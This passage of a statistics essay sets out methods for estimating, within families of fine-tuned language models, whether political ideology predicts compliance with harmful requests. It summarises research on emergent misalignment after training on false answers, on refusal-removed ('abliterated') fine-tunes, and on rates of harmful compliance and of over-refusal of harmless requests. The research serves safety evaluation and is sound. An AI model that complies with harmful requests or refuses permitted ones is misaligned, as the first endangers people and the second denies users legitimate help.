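The same arithmetic applies to any grouped data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers in each domain into five levels of wrongness, making 20 datasets. Before any training, they ran each dataset through the original Qwen2.5-7B and measured how strongly the model's internal activity matched a pattern associated with dishonesty.

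Within each domain, the dishonesty reading rose with the wrongness of the data, with rank correlations from 0.70 to 1.00 and a median of 0.80. Five datasets in random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.70 about 12 percent of the time, so a single domain at that level is not convincing. All four domains would reach that level by chance only about once in 5,000 attempts. Across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty reading correlated at only 0.05 with the misalignment of the models trained on them.

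The difference between the correlations of 0.80 and 0.05 can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the outcome changed too. The first correlation is between dishonesty and the wrongness of the data, while the second is between dishonesty and how the trained models behaved. The appendix that reports these figures doesn't calculate the correlation with and without pooling for the same outcome, which a like-for-like comparison would require.

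Pooling probably explains part of the fall. The domains start from different levels, and the sports data's dishonesty reading stays below zero even for the most wrong answers. In the paper's main experiment, on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, misalignment also rose in every domain as the training answers became harder for the model to believe. A positive trend within domains is therefore likely for misalignment as well, though its size is unknown. Two other readings kept much higher correlations after pooling, 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for Machiavellianism.

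The study groups training datasets by subject, so it is a close analogy for lineages but does not measure them. If every fine-tune of one base starts well to the left of every fine-tune of another, pooling them can hide a trend that holds within both groups.

### Two lineages from Hugging Face

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) provides real samples of this kind. Han and Takahashi wanted to restore refusals in published fine-tunes, but they first compared each fine-tune with its parent on 15 benchmarks. One panel has nine Llama-3.2-1B models: the parent (Meta's conversational version), the raw text predictor it was built from, and seven fine-tunes. The other has Qwen3-1.7B and four fine-tunes.

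The table gives each fine-tune's change from its parent in percentage points. Harmful compliance is averaged over five benchmarks, and refusal of harmless requests over three. The parents complied with 44 percent (Llama) and 36 percent (Qwen) of harmful requests.

| Fine-tune | Base | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | +5.7 | +1.7 |
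| code-instruct | Llama | +3.1 | −12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | +2.0 | −10.3 |
| Abliterated | Llama | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | −6.2 | +0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | +13.5 | +9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | +2.7 | +18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | −0.5 | +23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | −18.5 | +29.7 |

Fine-tunes of one base can differ a lot in compliance. The four Qwen models span 32 points, while the averages of the two lineages are only 12 points apart. A model's label is a poor guide to how much it complies. The abliterated Llama complied only 1.9 points more than its parent, while a model trained to write code exceeded its parent by 13.5 points.

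Some of these changes are probably measurement error. Three judge models labeled each of about 276,000 replies, and all three agreed on only 22 percent. Han and Takahashi also found replies that opened with instructions for an attack but that a majority of the judges had labeled as refusals. The researchers favored models with informative descriptions and chose them for variety, so the sample is not random.

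Neither panel has ideology scores, so neither can provide the correlation between ideology and harmful compliance. The table's two columns can still illustrate a within-lineage calculation on real models. One would expect fine-tunes that comply more with harmful requests to refuse fewer harmless ones, because a model with weaker refusals of every kind would do both. The correlation between harmful compliance and harmless refusals is −0.96 in the Qwen lineage and 0.07 in the Llama lineage. Subtracting each lineage's averages and combining the eleven fine-tunes gives −0.54, which describes neither lineage well.

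### What four fine-tunes can establish

The correlation of −0.96 comes from only four models, so it is less decisive than it looks. If two normally distributed scores are unrelated, a sample of four independent models is equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1. A correlation of at least 0.96 in either direction would therefore occur 4 percent of the time, and one of at least 0.90 would occur 10 percent of the time. Han and Takahashi measured four properties of each model, so a reader could choose among six correlations per lineage.

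The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is to transform it with a formula due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts both ends back to correlations. For $r = 0.90$ and $n = 4$, $z$ is 1.47 and its standard error is 1, so the ends are −0.49 and 3.43. Converted back, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.45 to 0.998. (The approximation is rough with so few points, but no better method would make the interval narrow.)

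Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, report a correlation of this size. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters and measured how far the characters' average answers differed. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models, each on three harmful datasets and one harmless one. They compared the change in this spread with the fall in a separate alignment score across each model's four fine-tunes. The correlations were 0.90 for Qwen3.5 and 0.96 for Qwen3.6.

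Costa and Vicente are appropriately cautious in presenting these fits as summaries of a trend. If the two models were independent, combining them would give an interval from 0.31 to 0.996, and a positive relation would be fairly secure. But both models learned from the same four datasets, so a peculiarity in one dataset could affect both correlations. The variables also differ from ideology and compliance, so only the sample size carries over.

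Lineages on public leaderboards can be much larger. The last two rows below use the 62 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B left in Tamura and colleagues' data after merges were excluded, and the 332 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B in Jin and colleagues' analysis.

| Fine-tunes of one base | 95% interval for r = 0.3 | 95% interval for r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.93 to 0.98 | −0.45 to 0.998 |
| 7 | −0.59 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.99 |
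| 62 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| 332 | 0.20 to 0.39 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

A correlation between ideology and compliance is more likely to be near 0.3 than 0.9, and a panel of seven fine-tunes is too small to detect one near 0.3. Even the two correlations from Han and Takahashi's panels, −0.96 and 0.07, are compatible with the same true correlation in both lineages, because their transformed values are only 1.8 standard errors apart.

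### Subtracting the parent's score

Han and Takahashi subtracted the parent's score from each fine-tune's score, and Costa and Vicente also measured change from the original model. Subtracting the lineage average instead can give very different results.

Subtracting the parent's score from every model's score doesn't change the correlation within a single lineage, because it moves every point on the plot by the same amount. An error in the parent's score therefore can't affect Costa and Vicente's correlation of 0.90, which they calculated separately for each base.

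The trouble starts when an analyst combines difference scores from several lineages. Let $u_{xg}$ and $u_{yg}$ be the errors in the ideology and compliance scores of lineage $g$'s parent. Every child's difference score contains the same two errors with their signs reversed. If these errors are unrelated to the real changes, the covariance across lineages of equal size becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d_x,d_y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_x,\Delta_y) + \mathrm{Cov}(u_x,u_y)$$

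where $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are the changes that the analyst would find with perfect parent scores. The second term is not zero if one fault affects both of the parent's scores.

In the example of the twelve invented models, suppose that each parent's true scores equal its lineage's averages. The tester runs the third parent with a faulty prompt template, which puts its ideology score 3 points too far left and its compliance score 15 points too low. This shifts the difference scores of all four of its children 3 points right on ideology and 15 points up on compliance, so one mistake looks like evidence from four models. The correlation across the twelve models' difference scores is then 0.67, although ideology and compliance are unrelated within every lineage.

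Subtracting the parent's score from each fine-tune's score would still leave differences between lineages, even if the parent's score were measured perfectly, because fine-tunes of one base can all change in the same direction. All four Qwen fine-tunes in Han and Takahashi's panel refused more harmless requests than their parent, by 20 points on average, while the seven Llama fine-tunes refused 2 points fewer. Subtracting the average score of each lineage's fine-tunes instead removes this gap.

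The lineage average is therefore the safer baseline for a within-lineage correlation. The parent's score is needed to measure how much fine-tuning changed compliance. It is also the only option when a base has a single published fine-tune, because the lineage average is then that model's own score and the difference is always zero. In either case, the parent should be tested several times, with different sets of requests if possible, since this takes little extra work and every comparison in the lineage depends on it.

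The tester also has to choose the right parent. Han and Takahashi counted the raw Llama model as a fine-tune when they averaged the changes in safety, and got a 4.9-point rise in compliance. Without it, the average rise is 3.1 points. The raw model complied 17 points more than the conversational one and did much worse on a set of cybersecurity requests and on general knowledge. Aegis-SFT-DPO has nearly the same profile, possibly because its makers started from the raw model. If so, most of its 14-point "rise" over the conversational model was there before they began. Compliance in the other six fine-tunes rose by an average of only 1.3 points.

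### Two runs of the same recipe

Models with the same parent, data and settings can still behave differently, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices. To measure the seed's effect, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination. They saved a version after each of five passes through the data. Extra runs that trained the Llama model on its own answers brought the total to 150 versions.

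They then counted how many of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests each version carried out. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes through Dolly carried out between 73 and 82 percent, depending only on the seed and on randomness in the models' replies. Results also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

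A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The seven Llama fine-tunes in Han and Takahashi's panel have a standard deviation of 6 points. If their scores varied across seeds and samples as much as in Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, about two fifths of the panel's variance could come from that variation. This scatter is unrelated to ideology, so it only weakens a within-lineage correlation.

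The random seed matters more when comparing two individual models. If a right-leaning fine-tune scores 6 points higher on harmful compliance than a left-leaning one, two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by as much. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, an experimenter would need about ten runs on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

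### Matched left and right training

An experimenter can assign political leanings to models instead of relying on the fine-tunes people happened to publish. Graham and colleagues did this by training models on left, right and balanced economics answers. They kept the base model, tone and number of training passes the same, so a later difference between the left and right versions can't come from the base model or from one maker's habit of removing refusals.

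They didn't run a standard set of harmful requests or count refusals, but two of their tests came close to measuring harmful compliance. One used 170 prompts to probe extreme political views, and some of these prompts asked the model to argue for such a view. A model that does so has complied with a harmful request. But the judge scored how extreme the reply was, so the result partly measures ideology.

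That test does show why a balanced version is worth training. On prompts about hard-right views, the right-trained and balanced models both scored 0.28 for extremity, while the original scored 0.09. Without the balanced model, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of right-wing content. In a second round of tests, the original scored 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-trained model 0.40. In both rounds, more than half of the right-trained model's increase came from training on economics answers of any slant, perhaps because the balanced answers themselves moved the model somewhat to the right.

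The other test used 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as abandoning chemotherapy. A judge scored each model from 0 to 1 on how firmly it pushed back. Supporting such a plan is harmful, though the user is not exactly making a request the model could refuse. The original model scored 0.74. The table compares six pairs of models that Graham and colleagues trained on data with opposite political associations.

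| Training data | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Economics, assistant's tone | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Practical business and finance | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Musical taste, conservative or progressive speaker | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Classical or popular music | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Classical or popular music, assistant's tone | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The right-leaning version pushed back more in three pairs, less in two and equally in one. The average difference is −0.02, and if the six pairs are independent, its 95 percent interval is about −0.16 to 0.13. The pairs show no consistent political effect, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate one in either direction. Each version came from a single training run, so the large gaps in the finance and music pairs could be due to the random seed. The two classical-music pairs are also weak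 tests of political effects, because a snobbish music professor is not clearly right-leaning.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured harmful compliance in a matched design that varied a factual claim rather than political slant. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on pairs of datasets that answered the same questions but assumed opposite versions of one fact, then tested the models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how much harmful help a reply gives. The model taught that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union scored 0.042, compared with 0.020 for the model taught the true result. The order reversed for cannabis legalization in Germany, where the model taught the false claim that Germany had rejected it scored 0.018, compared with 0.038 for the model taught the true outcome.

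All four scores are close to zero, and each comes from one seed, so chance could explain both differences. Still, the result is a reason not to use general misalignment as a substitute for compliance. Across the study's twelve facts, models gave more misaligned answers to open questions the more they still represented the true fact internally while stating the false one. In the two cases where the study measured compliance, it did not change in a consistent direction.

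An experiment on politics and compliance would combine these designs, with about ten seeds for each political version. It should leave out the ten SORRY-Bench requests for political persuasion, because a model's politics could directly affect its responses to them. Repeating the experiment on several bases would show whether the result depends on GPT-4.1 or Qwen, and a single regression can combine the results from all the bases.

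### What still differs within a lineage

Published fine-tunes of one base were not made this way. Their makers chose different recipes, and refusal removal can still confound the two scores.

The amount of training also varies. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma-3 12B on right-leaning data, doubling the rank of the adapter (the small set of added weights they trained) nearly doubled the model's ideological shift. Doubling the number of passes through the same data increased the shift by less. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose or stayed level with more passes. Heavier training can therefore increase both ideological shift and harmful compliance.

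The correlation this creates depends on which way the lineage's recipes move ideology scores. If most move the model right, heavily trained models will be further right and comply more. If left and right recipes are equally common, heavy training moves scores outward in both directions, and compliance plotted against ideology forms a U shape that a correlation coefficient may not detect at all. To check for this, an analyst can plot compliance against each model's distance from the parent's ideology score, ignoring direction.

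Lineages also have branches. When people build on an existing fine-tune, the resulting models share whatever that fine-tune changed, and subtracting the average of the whole lineage doesn't remove those shared changes. With enough models, the analyst can subtract each branch's average instead, but this discards every comparison between branches.

Even in a matched experiment, left-leaning and right-leaning answers may differ in how unfamiliar they are to the model. Fraser and colleagues found that training a Llama model on its own answers raised harmful compliance far less than training it on human answers to the same questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on mathematics answers the model strongly disbelieved made over 60 percent of its replies to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 4 percent for mildly wrong answers. Most models lean left, so right-leaning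 text could weaken refusals because it departs further from what the model would have written. Equally unfamiliar left-leaning text might do the same.

Graham and colleagues' results fit such an asymmetry. When they added an equal amount of neutral data, the left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half of its shift, while the right-trained one lost nearly all of it. They suggest that dilution weakens training more when it goes against the model's original leaning. Before training, an experimenter can calculate the probability that the original model assigns to each set of answers and choose left and right versions that are about equally improbable.

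## AI Cartography: mixed-effects models

A separate correlation for each lineage is too imprecise when most lineages are small, and averaging the correlations hides how much they differ. A mixed-effects model uses all the lineages in one regression to estimate the overall relation between ideology and compliance and how far individual lineages depart from it.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used mixed-effects models to analyze more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They warn of pseudo-replication, or counting related observations as if they were independent, which makes results look too precise and lets the largest model families dominate them. The study has no ideology or compliance scores, but it shows what researchers can learn about thousands of related models from a mixed-effects model, and how easily readers can misunderstand the results.

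### Where the variation in scores comes from

Hardy and colleagues treated each model's score on each of six benchmarks as one observation. They grouped the observations by benchmark, architecture, contributor and deployment. The contributor is mainly the Hugging Face account, though the grouping also reflects whether the model or its base has since disappeared. Deployment covers features such as whether the model is a merge or uses a chat format. The regression is

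$$\text{score} = \mu + u_{\text{benchmark}} + u_{\text{contributor}} + u_{\text{architecture}} + u_{\text{deployment}} + \text{interactions} + \varepsilon$$

Each $u$ is a random effect, which shifts all observations in a group by the same amount from the overall average $\mu$. The regression treats the shifts of each kind as draws from a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's variance. Dividing each variance by the total variance gives these shares.

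| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment | 1.9% |
| Interactions | 27.3% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% |

The benchmark share mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others. Without it, contributor accounts for about 15 percent of the remaining variance. Contributor explained more variance than architecture however finely Hardy and colleagues divided the groups. But in a Bayesian analysis, the 95 percent intervals were 3 to 13 percent for contributor and 2 to 10 percent for architecture, so the order is not certain.

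A contributor tends to reuse the same data, hardware and base models. The regression cannot separate these, so the contributor share does not measure skill. The share is a reason to include a term for the contributor, as well as one for the lineage, in an analysis of ideology and compliance.

### How much depends on size

Hardy and colleagues then added each model's size and let its effect differ between groups. They report that about 40 percent of the variance is linked to size. Size alone explains only 13.5 percent, or 26 percent after removing differences in benchmark difficulty. The 40 percent also includes variation in the effect of size, since extra parameters raise scores more on some benchmarks, or for some contributors, than for others.

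The 40 percent also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The regression measures size as the logarithm of the number of parameters in billions, which is zero for a model with one billion. The formula would still attribute some variance to size even if every model had seven billion parameters. The published variances imply that the average model has between six and seven billion parameters. Measuring size from that average would reduce the share from 40 to roughly 18 percent without changing the fitted relations. An analyst who lets the effect of ideology vary should likewise choose a meaningful zero for the ideology score, such as the lineage average.

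To judge whether one slope could describe the whole leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues compared the average slope $\beta$ with the variance of the slopes around it, $\tau^2$:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\tau^2}$$

This was 0.53 for raw benchmark scores. The published variances imply an average gain of about 11 points for a tenfold increase in size, with a standard deviation of about 10 points between contexts. If the slopes are normally distributed, larger models would do worse in about one context in seven.

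AI Cartography also estimated a general factor, the ability that best accounts for what a model's answers on all six benchmarks have in common. The size slope for this factor had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for raw scores. Part of the improvement comes from replacing six outcomes with one, because differences between benchmarks no longer count. Removing all slope variation that involves benchmarks from the raw-score calculation would raise its reliability to about 0.70.

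The rest of the gap is hard to interpret because the two figures measure different kinds of stability. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the 0.97 is based on how much the slope varied when Hardy and colleagues redrew the test questions. The 0.53 reflects variation across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployments. Hardy and colleagues caution that the figures are not directly exchangeable. A slope can be nearly the same for every sample of questions and still differ between lineages, so an analyst of ideology and compliance should check for both kinds of variation.

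### A regression for ideology and compliance

Let $y_{ig}$ be the compliance of model $i$ in lineage $g$, $x_{ig}$ its ideology score and $\bar{x}_g$ the average ideology score of its lineage. Let $c_{ig}$ be its capability, and let $R_{ig}$ be 1 if its maker removed its refusals and 0 otherwise. A suitable regression is

$$y_{ig} = \beta_0 + \beta_W(x_{ig}-\bar{x}_g) + \beta_B\bar{x}_g + \gamma c_{ig} + \delta R_{ig} + a_g + b_g(x_{ig}-\bar{x}_g) + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

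The coefficient relevant to a fine-tuner is $\beta_W$, the average difference in compliance between two models of the same lineage, with the same capability and recipe, whose ideology scores differ by one point. The coefficient $\beta_B$ compares whole lineages, so it includes the effects of everything developers did differently before fine-tuning.

The random intercept $a_g$ lets a lineage comply more or less than its other features predict. The random slope $b_g$ lets the relation between ideology and compliance differ across lineages. If $\beta_W$ is 0.03 and $b_g$ is −0.05 in some lineage, a model there that is one point further right than its relatives complies 2 percentage points less, whereas in the average lineage it would comply 3 points more.

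The regression estimates the standard deviation of these slopes, which can matter more than their average. With both scores in standard units, an average slope of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would mean that about a quarter of lineages have a negative slope.

The regression estimates a small lineage's slope partly from the other lineages. Suppose four fine-tunes of one base give a slope of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.5. With the average and standard deviation just given, the regression would estimate a slope of about 0.39 for that lineage, because four models are weak evidence for such an unusual slope.

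Adjusting for the finished model's capability can again hide part of an effect. The recipe term is an ordinary coefficient because refusal removal is a suspected confounder and has only two values here. If the data contain hundreds of recipes, the analyst can give each one a random intercept but should also include the average ideology score of the models made with it. A further random intercept for each uploader would account for similarities among that person's models.

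### Why the lineage average belongs in the regression

If we leave out $\bar{x}_g$ and regress compliance on the raw ideology score, a random intercept for each lineage removes only some of the differences between lineages. The regression assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to ideology, so it also uses comparisons between lineages to estimate the slope. If left-leaning bases also refuse more, that assumption is false and the confounding biases the estimate.

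With lineages of equal size $m$, and ignoring the other variables, the estimated slope is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{S_W\beta_W+\theta S_B\beta_B}{S_W+\theta S_B}, \qquad \theta=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2+m\sigma_a^2}$$

Here $S_W$ and $S_B$ are the variances of ideology within and between lineages, and $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the intercept and residual variances. The weight $\theta$ shrinks as lineages grow, so the blending is worst when lineages are small.

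The table uses the earlier invented example, in which differences between base models account for the whole pooled correlation. The correct within-lineage slope is therefore zero. With many lineages and both scores in standard units, a regression that ignores lineage gives a slope of 0.25.

| Models per lineage | Slope with a random intercept only |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
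| 50 | 0.01 |

Real datasets can be close to the top row. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, collected 285 models from 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family. They gave each family a random effect and assumed it was unrelated to model size, so their estimates of the effect of size rely partly on comparisons between families.

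Including the lineage average solves the problem for ideology. In a model without random slopes or other variables, $\beta_W$ then equals the slope estimated after subtracting lineage averages. The analyst should also split capability and recipe into lineage averages and departures from them, or their coefficients will blend the two relations.

### Fixed effects and cluster-robust errors

Economists often prefer fixed effects, which give each lineage its own intercept without assuming that the intercepts come from a common distribution. This removes every stable difference between lineages, measured or not. It also makes it impossible to estimate $\beta_B$ or the effect of anything that all members of a lineage share, such as the base model's original capability.

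Cluster-robust standard errors leave the slope unchanged and recompute its uncertainty from the residuals, allowing for any pattern of correlation among the residuals of models from the same lineage. In a regression that ignores lineage, they give a more realistic confidence interval, but the slope still mixes the relation within lineages with the relation between them.

| Method | Slope | Uncertainty |
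|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression with cluster-robust errors | Mixes within and between | Allows for resemblance within lineages |
| Fixed effects with ordinary errors | Within lineages | Too small if slopes differ |
| Fixed effects with cluster-robust errors | Within lineages | Allows for differing slopes, given enough lineages |
| Mixed-effects model with lineage averages | Within and between, separately | Correct if the random effects are |

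If slopes differ between lineages, their average can be much less certain. In the earlier example of 400 models in eight lineages, the within-lineage relation had a standard error of about 0.05. If the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average slope for lineages in general is about 0.12, mostly because there are only eight lineages.

Fixed effects and mixed-effects models also weight lineages differently. Suppose one lineage has 332 fine-tunes and another has 12, and ideology scores vary equally within each. Fixed effects give the larger lineage about 28 times the weight. A mixed-effects model with the same variation in slopes gives it about twice the weight, because even a perfectly measured slope describes just one lineage. Fixed effects therefore come closer to describing the average fine-tune, while the mixed-effects model comes closer to describing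 the average lineage.

### A precedent from language families

Linguists have used a method that estimates both relations at once. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) asked whether languages that put grammatical markers at the start of words also tend to put words like "in" before the noun. Among 422 languages, 92 percent of the strongly prefixing ones put these words before the noun, compared with 21 percent of the strongly suffixing ones.

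Instead of treating one trait as the outcome, Jäger modeled both together, which suits data where nobody assigned either trait. In the notation for fine-tunes, the two scores are

$$x_{ig}=\mu_x+\alpha_{xg}+e_{x,ig}, \qquad y_{ig}=\mu_y+\alpha_{yg}+e_{y,ig}$$

The correlation between $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ is the between-lineage correlation $r_B$, and the correlation between $e_x$ and $e_y$ is the within-lineage correlation $r_W$. This version treats each lineage's true average as unknown, which helps when lineages are small. With four models per lineage in the invented example, regressing on observed averages would give a between-lineage slope of 0.36 instead of the true 0.42.

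The table gives Jäger's estimates, with 95 percent intervals, for the word-order question and for a claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds.

| Traits | Ignoring families | Between families | Within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes and prepositions | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) |
| Speakers and sounds | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |

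The within-family estimate of 0.50 is almost uninformative. Jäger's analysis began by treating every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely, which corresponds to an interval from −0.95 to 0.95, and the data barely narrowed that interval. Jäger estimates that only about 12 percent of the variance in the first trait and 4 percent in the second lies within families. The data are also coarse, with five categories for one trait and two for the other. Reporting only the strong correlation across families would hide how uncertain the within-family correlation is.

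The question about speakers and sounds had better data, with numerical measurements for 1,182 languages and between 37 and 48 percent of the variance within families. This was enough to show that the correlation was close to zero within families, although it was 0.39 when all the languages were pooled. Fine-tunes with intraclass correlations of 0.5 or 0.6 would be closer to this case, unless the willingness test has only a few questions.

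Jäger then replaced the simple family groups with a tree, so that closely related languages could resemble each other more than distant ones in the same family. The within-family correlation between prefixes and prepositions became 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. This figure describes changes along the branches of the tree, so it is not just a more precise version of the 0.50. The within-family correlation between speakers and sounds remained near zero.

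Jäger concludes that the near-zero result essentially rules out a direct causal link between speakers and sounds. That conclusion is reasonable for well-measured traits but would be too strong for fine-tunes, because a noisy ideology score can also bring a within-lineage correlation close to zero.

### Clustering of test questions

Test questions can also be clustered, and correcting for this is easy to confuse with correcting for related models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on one reading test, but by only 10 percent on another.

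Harmful requests in a list also fall into groups. Suppose a list of 400 requests covers 40 topics with ten requests each, and a model's responses within a topic correlate at 0.3. The list is then about as informative as 108 unrelated requests. For a model that complies with 30 percent of requests, the standard error of the compliance rate rises from 2.3 to 4.4 percentage points. This makes each compliance score less reliable but does not change the number of independent lineages.

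*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach from two models to many. The main test compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. A random effect for subject alone gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130, because the models got many of the same questions wrong and the regression could compare them question by question.

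Three of the six models are versions of Mistral-7B and two are versions of Yi-6B. This overlap is acceptable because the study compares the performance of only these particular models, giving each its own coefficient. A study of ideology draws conclusions about models in general, so it has to treat its models and their lineages as a sample.

An analyst can handle both kinds of clustering by modeling each reply. Let $p_{iq}$ be the probability that model $i$ complies with request $q$:

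$$\ln\frac{p_{iq}}{1-p_{iq}} = \eta_i + d_q + h_{gq}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the right-hand side of the earlier regression, $d_q$ is a random effect for the request, and $h_{gq}$ lets a lineage be unusually willing or unwilling to comply with that request. The residual for each model, $\varepsilon_{ig}$, must stay in $\eta_i$. Testing 400 models on 400 requests gives 160,000 replies but only 400 ideology scores, so without that residual the regression would greatly overstate how much evidence the replies provide.

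### Few lineages and singular fits

Random effects work best with many groups. The mathematical guarantees that Cai and colleagues give for their method hold only as the number of families grows without limit. With eight lineages, the standard deviation of the slopes would be very uncertain even if each slope were measured perfectly. An estimate of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

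Small samples also produce singular fits, in which the estimated variance is exactly zero or the estimated correlation is exactly 1 or −1. Suppose eight lineages have about a dozen fine-tunes each, and their true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2. Chance differences between the observed slopes would be larger than the real ones, and the estimated slope variance would be zero about a third of the time. An analyst could easily misread a zero estimate as proof that the relation is the same in every lineage.

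Mandujano Reyes ran into this problem in a simulation, where a regression on weakly clustered yes-or-no data estimated both variances as zero and so detected no clustering. Hardy and colleagues got a singular fit when they let intercepts and slopes correlate, and they fixed those correlations at zero in their main analysis. The contributor's share was about 8 percent with that restriction and 12 percent without it. Simplifying is sensible, but the analyst should report how much the main slope changes. A Bayesian analysis with a mild prior on the variances also avoids estimates of exactly zero, although with eight lineages the prior will noticeably affect the answer.

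### Whether a base and its instruction-tuned version are one family

The number of lineages depends on how the analyst defines them. Developers often release both a raw text predictor and a version trained to follow instructions, and people fine-tune both. Cai and colleagues count Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as separate families because the effect of instruction tuning is hard to predict. *Sloth* (2024) supports this choice, reporting that across model families, instruction tuning greatly improved instruction-following, moderately reduced reasoning and had mixed effects on knowledge.

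The distinction is probably more important for harmful compliance, because Han and Takahashi's raw Llama model complied far more than the conversational one. If an analyst groups the descendants of both models into one lineage, and people who want right-leaning models tend to start from the raw version, a difference caused by the developer's safety training will look like an effect of ideology.

Separate families avoid this, but dividing 285 models among 170 families leaves only 115 independent comparisons within families, and a family with one model contributes none. The two versions are not independent either, since they share most of their training.

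A good compromise is to nest released versions within lineages, give each lineage and each version a random intercept, and measure a fine-tune's ideology relative to its version's average. Standard errors should still be clustered by whole lineage.

### What no mixed-effects model repairs

Random effects for lineages account only for what the members of a lineage share. An unrecorded difference between members, such as the amount of training, can still confound $\beta_W$. Finding a similar slope in every lineage would not rule this out, because a confounder that works the same way in every lineage would also produce similar slopes.

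No choice of random effects can account for models missing from the sample, or separate the effect of ideology from that of a training recipe used on every right-leaning model and no left-leaning model. Hardy and colleagues also warn against reading their estimates as causal, because the data are observational and the quality of the labels is unknown.

Measurement error also biases the slopes, because the regression treats ideology scores as exact. In the earlier example, a score with a reliability of 0.8 overall had a reliability of 0.5 within lineages, so the estimated $\beta_W$ would be half its true value. Averaging over a large lineage removes most of the random error, so $\beta_B$ would be nearly correct. If both true slopes were 0.4, the estimates would be about 0.2 within lineages and 0.4 between them, and the analyst might mistake the difference for a separate influence of base models.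 Scoring every model on two matching versions of the questionnaire would let the analyst estimate the random error and correct both slopes, but it would not remove a bias that affects both versions, such as a tendency to agree with statements.
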